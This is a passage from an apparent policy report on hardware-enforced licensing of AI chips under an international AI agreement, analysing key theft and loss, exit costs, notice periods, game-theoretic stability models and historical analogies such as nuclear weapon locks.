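| Secret use of a key | Verifier-controlled | An ally whose chips the Verifier secretly licenses | Other members | Only if they can inspect the Verifier's records or the chips |
| Secret use of a key | Distributed | Any *k* parties that collude | The remaining parties | Only with a reliable shared record or chip reports |
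| Destroyed key | Prover-controlled | The Prover's rivals | Prover | Yes, though the Prover might hide the loss |
| Destroyed key | Verifier-controlled | The Prover's rivals | Prover | Yes, but the Prover may suspect a deliberate refusal |
| Destroyed key | Distributed | The Prover's rivals | Prover, once fewer than *k* keys remain | Yes, when signers stop responding |
| Cut communications | Prover-controlled | Prover, if it wants to hide licences | Verifier | Yes, but the cause may be unclear |
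| Cut communications | Verifier-controlled | The Prover's rivals | Prover | Yes, but it may look like a refusal |
| Cut communications | Distributed | Parties that want to block licences | Prover, if it can reach fewer than *k* signers | Yes, but the cause may be unclear |

### Stolen keys

A stolen key is useful only to someone with access to chips that accept it. Under Verifier-controlled licensing, the Prover has those chips, so it is the most obvious thief. It could keep requesting ordinary licences while forging extra ones, and the Verifier's records would show nothing unusual. The Verifier would have to detect the extra work through the chips' reports, the site's power use or an inspection.

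Under Prover-controlled licensing, a company or smuggler in the Prover's territory might steal the key that signs licences, to run chips without the government's permission. The government itself has no need to steal it. The Verifier would gain no computing power from a stolen key, but it could forge licences and present them as evidence that the Prover had cheated. Each licence should therefore include something the Verifier cannot forge, such as a nonce that the chip has signed with its own secret key.

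Sharing control makes theft harder. Suppose each of five sites has a 5% chance of losing its share to the same thief during the life of the agreement, and the risks are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an outsider would have about a 0.12% chance of stealing enough shares. If the Prover already holds one of the five, it needs only two more and has about a 1.4% chance. Both chances are lower than the 5% risk for a single key, but the Prover's higher chance is a reason to raise the threshold when it holds a share.

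Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, but this limits the damage from a theft only if the keys aren't all kept in the same building.

### Lost keys

If the public key is permanent, losing every copy of the signing key disables the chips for good. A million H100s would have cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices. The owner bears this loss wherever the key is kept, but the owner's government can protect the key itself only under Prover-controlled licensing. Under Verifier-controlled licensing, the Prover depends on the security of a building in another country, perhaps one that its own forces might otherwise want to attack.

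Backups reduce the risk of loss but give thieves more targets. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that each site has an independent 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of destruction.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One key at one site | 5% | 5% |
| Complete copies at three sites | 14% | 0.01% |
| Five shares, any three of which can sign | 0.12% | 0.12% |

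Sharing a key can therefore reduce both risks at once. A government can remain the sole Licensor and still divide the key among several of its own agencies. These figures would overstate the protection if the agencies used the same equipment or reported to the same official, since one failure could then affect several shares.

### Cut communications

When the Prover issues its own licences, a broken international link leaves its chips running but may prevent the Verifier from seeing the licences. The Prover could cut the link deliberately and blame an accident. An agreement could therefore require inspections after the link has been down for a certain period, and require the Prover to store its records for later checking.

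Under Verifier-controlled licensing, the same broken link eventually stops the Prover's chips. Someone who wanted the agreement to collapse could cut a cable during a crisis, when the Prover would be most likely to mistake the interruption for a refusal to issue licenses. Couriers and satellite links offer some protection, but a war or blockade might stop those too.

Distributed licensing can survive a broken link if the Prover can still reach *k* signers. The signers' locations matter as much as their number, because signers on several continents are less likely to become unreachable at the same time than signers in one region. But if the rule requires signatures from both sides in a conflict, a missing signature from either side blocks the license, even if every other signer is online.

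## What leaving the agreement costs under each design

If a state leaves an agreement, the other members will probably stop signing its licences. The harm to that state depends on whether it needs their signatures and how much computing it can do without them.

### Measuring exit cost

Exit cost here means the computing power that a state loses over time by leaving, compared with what it would have had as a member. A leaver may also face sanctions or lose allies, but those costs depend much less on who issues the licences. Five things determine the loss of computing power:

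- how many unlicensed chips the state already has
- how quickly it can make or buy more
- how long its current licences last
- how long it takes to get the first locked chips working without a licence
- how quickly it can unlock the rest after that

Chips differ in speed, so a real estimate would have to count computing power instead of chips. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their maximum rated speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, but warns that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. For simplicity, this example assumes that all chips are equally fast.

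### A worked example

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 licensed chips and 200,000 unlicensed ones. After leaving the agreement, it makes 15,000 unlicensed chips a month. Its licences last one month, and it renewed all of them on the day it left. Its engineers take 12 months to find a way past the lock and then unlock 30,000 chips a month. Suppose also that no chips break, and that the state would have made as many new chips if it had stayed. All these numbers are illustrative.

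Under prover control, a state that leaves the agreement keeps signing its own licences. It has every chip it would have had as a member, so it loses nothing by leaving.

Under Verifier control, the licensed chips stop after a month. From month 12 until the last chip is unlocked, the number of usable chips after *t* months is

*N*(*t*) = 200,000 + 15,000*t* + 30,000(*t* − 12)

| Months after leaving | Usable chips, Prover-controlled | Usable chips, Verifier-controlled |
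|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 6 | 1.29 million | 290,000 |
| 12 | 1.38 million | 380,000 |
| 18 | 1.47 million | 650,000 |
| 24 | 1.56 million | 920,000 |

Under the verifier-controlled design, a party that leaves loses a total of about 16.5 million chip-months (one chip-month is one chip running for one month) over the first 18 months, more than two-thirds of what it would have had by staying. It doesn't finish unlocking its chips until month 46.

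### When licences need three of five signatures

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the result depends on how many other signatories keep signing for the leaver. If the leaver is one of the five and at least two others keep signing for it, its chips run just as they would under Prover control, and it has 1.29 million at month 6. If fewer than two do, the licensed chips stop and it has 290,000.

If each of the other four signatories had an independent 25% chance of siding with the leaver, the chance that at least two did would be about 26%. A leaver without a share of its own would need help from three of the five signatories, which would have about a 10% chance. Real governments don't decide independently, since members of the same alliance will often choose the same side, so the choice of signatories may matter more to a state than the number of signatures. A state with two dependable allies among the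 signatories can leave and lose almost nothing, while a state with none would lose nearly as much as under Verifier control.

Support may also be temporary. If two signatories help for six months and then stop, the leaver still has 1.29 million usable chips at month 6 but only 650,000 at month 18. Until it can unlock its chips, it depends on those two governments, which could demand concessions.

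Even if the remaining members replaced everybody's shares after the exit, two allies could still help the leaver with old shares they had secretly kept.

Scher and colleagues list licences that need several parties' approval as one way to discourage withdrawal, though their draft treaty doesn't include them. They also mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. After a permanent shutdown, a state that left could not recover its chips by breaking a lock or by rejoining. If licences only lapse, the members can restart the chips as soon as the state returns.

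### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the result under Verifier control changes with different assumptions. The last row changes two of them at once.

| Change to the example | Usable chips at month 6 | Usable chips at month 18 | Chip-months lost in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 | 650,000 | 16.5 million |
| One-week licences | 290,000 | 650,000 | 17.2 million |
| Three-month licences | 290,000 | 650,000 | 14.5 million |
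| Unlocking starts after month 3 | 380,000 | 920,000 | 13.6 million |
| No unlocking within 18 months | 290,000 | 470,000 | 17.0 million |
| Only half of the 1.2 million chips licensed | 690,000 | 1.05 million | 9.7 million |
| Unlocking 300,000 a month after month 12 | 290,000 | 1.47 million | 12.7 million |
| Unlocking 300,000 a month after month 3 | 1.19 million | 1.47 million | 3.7 million |

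The licensed share affects the loss more than the licence period or the time to the first circumvention does. Reducing the number of licensed chips by 40%, from 1,000,000 to 600,000, reduces the loss by 41%. Halving the time to the first circumvention reduces it by 10%, and doubling the licence period reduces it by 6%.

The time to the first circumvention has little effect only because unlocking is slow afterwards, as Petrie intended with his security blocks. If the leaver instead found a firmware flaw after three months that unlocked all the chips at once, it would lose only 2 million chip-months. If it had found the flaw before leaving, it would lose none.

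A party that leaves the agreement may not get full use of its last licences. In Petrie's design, a single power cut would erase whatever remained of them. A chip that combines blocks on daily licences with blocks on monthly ones would also stop soon after the daily licences ran out.

A licence that counts work instead of time, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, would be more useful to a state that leaves the agreement. If idle chips kept their allowances, the state could run a sixth of its licensed chips at a time, or about 167,000, for six months. The total would still be a million chip-months, but the state could save them for its most important work.

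The other members may badly misjudge how many unlicensed chips a state has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total computing power. If the state in the example had 290,000 unlicensed chips, it would lose 78% of its computing power along with the licensed million. If it had 1.6 million, it would lose only 38%. The other members might therefore think that leaving would be ruinous for the state when the state knew it would not be.

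The licensed share of chips should rise over time, because unlicensed chips wear out and their replacements have locks. A party that left in the fifth year would then lose more than one that left in the first.

### Making new chips

A state that can make its own chips can rebuild its computing power without breaking any locks. In the example, new production starts 12 months before unlocking, and unlocking doesn't catch up until month 24. But at 15,000 chips a month, production alone would take about five and a half years to replace the million chips that stopped.

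China has the most reason to consider this route. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, or 50,000 a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. If each did 30% as much work as a licensed chip, that output would match the 15,000 a month in the example.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips' processors with data. The estimate includes memory that Huawei stockpiled from abroad or obtained through smugglers. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A party that left the agreement while its suppliers stayed in might face the same limit on supply.

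This obstacle may shrink, as Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow through 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated performance, and attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports. An agreement that put locks only in Nvidia's chips would therefore cover a shrinking part of China's computing power.

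If Chinese factories also had to fit locks, China would need a version of each chip without one when it left the agreement. Its engineers could leave out a firmware lock quickly, but removing thousands of lock circuits from a chip's design would take longer unless they had prepared the new design in advance.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A state that wanted to replace its licensed chips would have to expand its known factories, which would give the other members some warning.

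Replacing broken chips also uses up part of the new production. If 0.5% of chips failed each month, a state with 1.2 million working chips would lose 6,000 a month, or 40% of the example's new production. Even under the Prover-controlled design, breakdowns could hurt a state that left the agreement if it had relied on foreign suppliers for replacements.

### Chips in neutral data centres

An agreement can penalise exit without giving anyone else control of the licences. States could place some of their chips in data centres under neutral control, which both the Prover and the Verifier inspect and monitor. A state that leaves forfeits the chips it has there, so it can't use them even if it knows how to break their locks.

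Keeping chips in neutral data centres makes the biggest difference under Prover control, where a state that leaves would otherwise lose no computing power. Suppose the state in the example keeps half of its million licensed chips in these centres. After leaving, it has 790,000 usable chips at month 6 instead of 1.29 million, and it loses 9 million chip-months over 18 months. For the loss to be as large as under Verifier control, the state would have to keep about 914,000 chips there.

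Under Verifier control, the neutral sites add little to the leaver's losses at first, because the licensed chips would have stopped after a month anyway. The sites matter more later, because the leaver can eventually unlock the chips at home but never recovers those at the neutral sites. The leaver also falls further behind its rivals if the host lets the remaining members use the forfeited chips, whereas nobody else can use the locked chips in the leaver's own territory.

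Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which important AI infrastructure is located in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it after a state withdraws. The agreement would have to stop a state from bringing its chips home just before leaving, for instance by requiring both sides to approve any removal.

Chips used for training are the easiest to send abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas services that answer users' questions work better with data centres nearby. This suits an agreement that limits training, although the state would also place valuable models and data in another country.

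The paper concerns American data centres abroad, but neutral sites would have some of the same problems. The host gains leverage over the owner that it could use in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the equipment elsewhere would be expensive. Spreading the chips among several hosts would reduce this leverage.

A state could also lose its chips without leaving the agreement. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's physical safety. If a war between other countries destroyed a neutral data centre, the states with chips there would have less to lose by leaving.

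### Notice periods

Arms treaties usually require a state to give notice before it leaves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two of its negotiators, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that a departing state must also give its reasons to the other members and to the UN Security Council. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires six months' notice, according to *Article IX*, a commentary on its withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues cite 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year for the Outer Space Treaty, and propose 12 months in their own draft agreement.

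All these notice periods are longer than a one-month licence. If the Verifier stopped signing licences as soon as it received notice, the state's chips would stop working while the state was still a member. The agreement therefore has to specify whether the Verifier must keep issuing licences during the notice period.

The table applies this choice to the worked example. It counts losses from the day the state gives notice, assuming that the state's engineers start work on the locks that day. Where the Verifier keeps signing licences, the last ones expire when the notice period ends.

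| Verifier's duty after notice | Chip-months lost in 18 months |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5 million |
| Sign for three months | 14.5 million |
| Sign for six months | 11.5 million |
| Sign for twelve months | 5.5 million |

A year of guaranteed licences would remove two-thirds of the loss, so this clause could matter much more than the licence period.

The case for continuing to issue licences during the notice period is that the departing state is still a member with the same duties, and the others may persuade it to stay. If a state lost most of its chips as soon as it gave notice, it would have a strong reason to prepare in secret and leave without warning. But the state could use the extra time to study the locks, build up its factories and finish work that depended on the licensed chips.

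North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows how little a notice period may achieve. In 1993, inspectors asked to visit sites that North Korea had not declared. It refused, gave three months' notice of withdrawal, and offered no inspections during that time. It cancelled the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it decided to leave in 2003, it gave only one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the period in 1993.

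A licensing agreement could guard against both tactics. The Verifier's duty to sign licences would end if inspections stopped, and a cancelled notice would not count towards a later one. The Verifier could also switch to daily licences during the notice period, so the chips would stop working soon after the state turned inspectors away.

These rules should also apply to a state that stops cooperating without formally leaving. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but did not withdraw. If the Verifier's duty to sign ended only after formal notice, a state could suspend its participation and keep its licences.

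Somebody would have to decide whether the leaver was still complying. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the NPT's negotiators brought in the Security Council so that it could act if a withdrawal threatened peace. But the Council did not stop North Korea in 1993 or 2003, largely because China opposed an order and could veto it, and North Korea benefited from the inaction. Under Verifier control, a similar deadlock would hurt the leaver, because its chips would stop unless the Verifier chose to keep signing licenses.

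The leaver may also say that the other side broke the agreement first. In 2020 the United States accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over members' territory, and gave six months' notice that it would leave (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, 2020). With mutual licensing, the state accused of cheating might be the one that signs the leaver's licences. Even if the violation were real, the leaver would then lose the use of its chips unless a neutral party could order the licences to continue.

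Scher and colleagues would use the 12-month notice period very differently, requiring the leaver to hand over all its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable by the end of it. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties. The leaver would lose more than under any of the licensing designs, but only if it cooperated. The Verifier could use licences to apply some pressure, for example by licensing fewer chips each month and refusing any further licences if the leaver fell behind in handing over the rest.

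### What exit costs the states that stay

Under mutual licensing, the state that stays may lose as much as the one that leaves. If A leaves and B stops licensing A's chips, A will probably stop licensing B's. With the chip numbers from the example, each state would have 290,000 usable chips at month 6.

A neutral custodian could protect B by holding a copy of the key for B's chips and releasing it if A left. B could then keep its chips running while A's stopped. But A would want protection too, in case B broke the agreement and forced A to leave, so the custodian would have to judge which state was at fault before releasing the key.

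A departure does less harm to those who stay in a 3-of-5 system, because the other four signatories can still issue licences. But any two of them can now block a licence, whereas before it took three. If each site is available 99% of the time, average downtime rises from about five minutes a year to about five hours a year until a new signatory joins.

Refusing licences can also disable chips that belong to companies from the states that stay in the agreement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and American companies run data centres in many other countries. If one of those countries left the agreement, refusing to license the chips there would stop its government from using them, but the American owners would bear much of the financial loss.

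The remaining members also have to consider what the leaver can do with the chips that still work. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as assumed in earlier examples, 200,000 unlicensed chips could reach a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a day and a half. Verifier control can't prevent that, but it can delay much larger projects.

The licence period matters for these larger projects. With one-month licences, the leaver can use all 1.2 million chips for the first month. If the chips worked together efficiently, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 100 times the limit, in about 24 days. With one-week licences, the leaver would complete about 29% of the run before its licensed chips stopped, and would finish the rest on its unlicensed chips a little over three months after the exit. Shortening the licences from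 a month to a week adds less than 5% to the leaver's loss over 18 months, but it gives the other members more than two extra months to respond to that run.

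## Whether a costly exit makes an agreement more stable

A state that would lose most of its computing power by leaving an agreement has less to gain from leaving, so it is more likely to stay. If it leaves anyway, it has to unlock its chips or make new ones before it can race at full speed, which gives the other members time to respond. Aarne and Petrie count this among the main advantages of rules that the hardware enforces, since no member could suddenly abandon them.

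An agreement that relies on verification alone lacks this protection. Its members let others check what their chips are doing, but the chips can still run any workload. If the agreement collapses, every member can switch all its chips to forbidden work the same day. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

They still think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as the verification works, mainly because of what could happen if only one side's locks failed.

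### When only one side can unlock its chips

Suppose states A and B have both locked their chips, and A secretly finds a firmware flaw that unlocks all of its own. A starts training forbidden models, and B eventually finds out. If the agreement relied on verification alone, B could drop the limits at once and start catching up. With locked chips, B first has to find its own way to unlock them, and A's lead grows in the meantime. If A also issues B's licences, it can stop B's chips completely.

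A can pay a laboratory to look for such a flaw, keep to the agreement in the meantime, and cheat only if the laboratory finds one. Poor odds of success therefore do little to discourage the search. B can work this out too, and may suspect A of cheating even when A has found nothing. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of falling so far behind could make hardware-enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

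Shared testing would reduce the danger. Aarne and Petrie propose a programme that gives security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. If the researchers report every flaw to all the members at once, no member gains a lead, though each state could still keep secret any flaws it finds itself.

### A model of the decision to cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when cheating would pay. Two equal states have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. When one discovers that the other has cheated, it also abandons the limits, and the two race until one wins. The model has four quantities:

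- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 1.5, a state values winning one and a half times as much as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, assuming that no catastrophe happens.

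Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The first state to defect can therefore expect

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

and cheating pays if this is more than 1. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the first defector has a 75% chance of winning. With no risk of catastrophe, it would expect 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so it would cheat. The expected value falls to 1 when the risk of catastrophe is 11.1%, and above that level it does better by cooperating. If its chance of winning is only 60%, it can expect at most 0.9, so cooperation is better whatever the risk.

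The table gives the break-even risk of catastrophe for other values. Cheating pays only if the risk is lower than this.

| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 60% chance | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Cheating never pays | Cheating never pays | 11.1% | 25.9% |
| 2 | Cheating never pays | 16.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

If the risk is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), but their formula gives 1 − 1/U(W). If a win is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is therefore 33% rather than the 67% given by the printed expression.

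They consider 1.5 a reasonable value for winning. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. They assume a risk of catastrophe of at least 10%, citing a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous than that. With a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10%, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%.

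### Open exit and secret cheating under each placement

The model describes secret cheating, but the same formula can apply to a state that leaves openly. Who issues the licences affects P(W|D) in both cases, because it determines how many chips each side can use in the race.

As a rough illustration, suppose two states each have the chips from the earlier exit example, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the usable chips. Six months after the break, a state has 1.29 million usable chips if its licences continue and 290,000 if they stop. In the third column of the table, the leaver has four times as many chips of every kind as its rival. In the last column, one of two equal states has secretly learned to unlock all its chips.

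| Who issues the licences | Leaver's chance, equal states | Leaver's chance, four times the chips | Cheat's chance after unlocking its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state issues its own | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Each state issues the other's, and both refuse | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Five parties under a 3-of-5 rule, most backing the state that kept the agreement | 18% | 47% | 50% |
| Five parties under a 3-of-5 rule, most backing the state that broke it | 82% | 95% | 82% |

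At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement wherever the chance is above 74%. In the first three rows, equal states have no reason to leave openly, even where they would lose no computing power by leaving. A large loss from leaving matters more for a state that is already ahead.

Mutual licensing doesn't change the larger state's chance of winning, because both sides lose the same share of their chips. It may still discourage that state from leaving, since the state would also lose computing power that its economy uses. The model doesn't include this loss. If the loss reduced the value of winning from 1.5 to less than about 1.39, the larger state would do better by staying.

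Under distributed licensing, the chances of a state that leaves depend mostly on which side the other parties take, since they can license one state and refuse the other.

The last column leaves out any head start the cheating party gained before its rival noticed. Cheating is easiest to start under Prover-controlled licensing, where the Prover only has to secretly issue extra licences, without breaking a lock or stealing a key.

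Fast detection shortens the head start under every placement. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection. However, the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could delay an inspection of its own sites.

### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is probably unrealistic, since a state would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state with a 60% chance of winning could expect a value of 1.02 from a race with no risk of catastrophe, so cooperation would no longer be better at every level of risk. For a state with a 75% chance, the break-even risk would rise from 11.1% to 16.7%.

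The model also assumes that the other side will never cheat, so it gives cooperation a guaranteed value of 1. Suppose instead that a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will cheat first. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the state should cheat once its own chance of winning by moving first is above about 66%, rather than 74%. Fear of a secret way past the locks could therefore cause an agreement to collapse even if nobody had found one.

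The risk of catastrophe may depend on the design of the agreement. If unlocked chips would make the race after a collapse more dangerous, both sides have more reason to avoid a collapse. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the first defector would need a 95% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. The agreement least likely to collapse might therefore also do the most harm if it did. Locks that slowed the race would make a collapse less dangerous but could also make leaving more tempting.

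The model also leaves out the possibility that a state with a large enough lead would slow down and take more care, which could reduce the danger. A high risk would therefore deter such a state less than the formula suggests.

Real violations also vary in seriousness, from refusing an inspection to training a forbidden AI system in a secret data centre. In the model, they all count as defection, and the agreement collapses once anybody discovers one. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement could recover from a small violation if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a while. Recovery would be harder after a state had secretly unlocked its chips, because the other side couldn't be sure that the state had given up the method.

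### How much time the other side has

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model of how long a state has to respond to secret cheating. In the model, two countries pause AI development when one is about six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the other catches up.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other side discovers the cheating in time and both race. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This equals 2.5 when *q* is about 32%, so discovery doesn't have to be nearly certain to deter cheating. But with less time to respond, the countries need more intensive monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's main example, they will pay for enough monitoring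 only if they have at least 6.9 months to discover the cheating.

The time the lagging country would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. It would need 12 months if it started on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. The agreement can therefore last until month 18.9. That limit falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. The catch-up time is also shorter when the rivals are closer together. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement fails from the start.

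Gan doesn't model hardware licences, and the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, but the results show how locks could either help or harm an agreement. If the locks on the cheat's chips keep working, they slow the cheat down and give the other side longer to respond. In one of Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the time it takes to catch up from 12 months to 13.5. The delay is short because the follower also learns from the leader's earlier discoveries.

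Locks on the honest state's chips can delay its response. By Gan's figures, an agreement would not work even on its first day if this delay exceeded about 5.1 months, because the leader needs 6.9 months to discover the cheating and the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. In the exit example, engineers took 12 months to unlock their first chips, so a state that had to break its own locks before responding would be far too slow.

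A costly exit therefore makes an agreement more stable if the locks are about equally hard for both sides to break and a state that has kept the agreement can quickly get licences to respond. It makes the agreement less stable if one side might unlock its chips much sooner than the other, especially if that side also issues the other's licences. The neutral custodian with a spare key described earlier could help a state that has kept the agreement respond faster.

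Aarne and Petrie describe an exception in which locks would be worth the danger. If a state could gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe within hours of breaking the rules, a response in kind would come too late, and only a lock could help. They wrote in 2025 that this scenario did not seem particularly plausible. The case for locks is stronger the less time a state would need to do serious damage.

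### How exit costs affect joining

A state deciding whether to join faces much the same choice as one deciding whether to cheat. Suppose the leading AI state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and winning is worth 1.5. Staying out then has an expected value of 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions to make up the difference.

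A state may demand more concessions if leaving an agreement is hard. A government doesn't know how dangerous AI will be, or whether its successors will want the same limits. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance against such uncertainty. These clauses encourage more states to join and can let them accept stricter commitments. If exit is too easy, members may leave whenever the rules become inconvenient, and others will put less effort into complying. If it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

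Prospective members may also bargain harder over terms they can't easily escape. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, draw on James Fearon's argument that agreements that are easier to enforce can be harder to reach, because each side will be bound by the terms for longer. Under verifier-controlled licensing, negotiators might respond by agreeing only to a training limit so high that it barely restricts anyone.

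Some evidence suggests that states don't always want easy exits. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 environmental treaties and their membership, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, though few treaties had them. A long notice period restricts each member but also protects it from others leaving suddenly. States could be attracted to mutual licensing for the same reason. But Peacock and colleagues note that a 24-month notice period is little more burdensome for a state than a 12-month one. Losing a million chips, by contrast, would be extremely expensive.

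A state may also have good reasons to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Under verifier-controlled licensing, a member that left to meet this threat could lose the use of its chips just when it needed them. To prevent this, the members would have to raise the limit together or keep licensing the one that left.

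Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke assumes that no member can stop another's chips. If members can do so, a dissatisfied state has a stronger reason to look for a way around the locks. Making exit very costly could therefore encourage states to do this work in secret, which is what makes costly exit dangerous.

### Escape clauses

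Trade agreements often let a member suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments want such escape clauses because they can't predict how much pressure they will face at home. Using the clause has to cost something, or governments would use it constantly. If it costs too much, they will abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. A moderate cost lets them suspend an obligation for a while and then resume complying.

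Helfer reports that members of the GATT, the main world trade agreement before 1995, used its best-known escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or face retaliation, but in practice both became rare. Later rules relied more on requiring a state to show that its circumstances justified the exception, and other members could challenge that justification before a tribunal.

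A licensing agreement could include a similar clause. A state that needed extra computing power in an emergency could receive more licences for three months, then fewer for the next six. This would suit a limit on total computing, because the state could make up for its extra use later, but not a ban on training a dangerous model, because the state would still have the model when it returned to the agreement.

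## How states have responded to outside control over equipment they hold

No state has yet let a rival license its AI chips, but states have held weapons, aircraft and machines that a foreign party could disable, or that they feared one could. Their reactions give some idea of which licensing designs they might accept. In nearly all these cases, the holder had no similar power over the foreign party, so the cases are closer to an exporter's lock than to mutual licensing.

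### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* says a PAL is meant to delay use and that the modern version allows only a limited number of tries. Unlike a hardware licence, the code doesn't have to be renewed.

The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the idea at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union developed its own locks and kept the codes. It gained more control over its own officers and gave up nothing. This arrangement resembles Prover-controlled licensing without a Verifier watching.

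According to the Carnegie Endowment (1999), the United States shared its nuclear safety secrets only with its closest European allies, because it feared that helping newer nuclear powers would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with several countries. He argues that rivals can pass on a simple idea at a distance, but that complex safeguards require their engineers to work closely together, which takes trust. Hardware licensing between states would also require close cooperation, because both sides would have to inspect the same licensing mechanism.

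Pakistan is the clearest case of a state fearing that another country could disable its weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad (2007) reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure the arsenal. Pakistan accepted equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but its officials suspected that American technology inside a warhead could contain a secret switch to disable the weapon.

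Pakistan could build its own locks instead, and it later said it had. It never had to decide on a firm American offer, because the United States had concluded that it could not legally share PALs and worried about revealing too much about its own weapons. The case shows that fear of hidden control can make a state wary even of a lock whose codes it would hold itself, but not how Pakistan would have responded to a lock it could inspect or one India also had to accept.

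### When allies accepted a second key

Britain accepted an arrangement much like two-of-two licensing. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-made Thor missiles. A British officer held the key needed to launch a missile, and an American officer at the site held the key needed to arm its warhead. A nuclear strike with these missiles therefore required both governments to agree.

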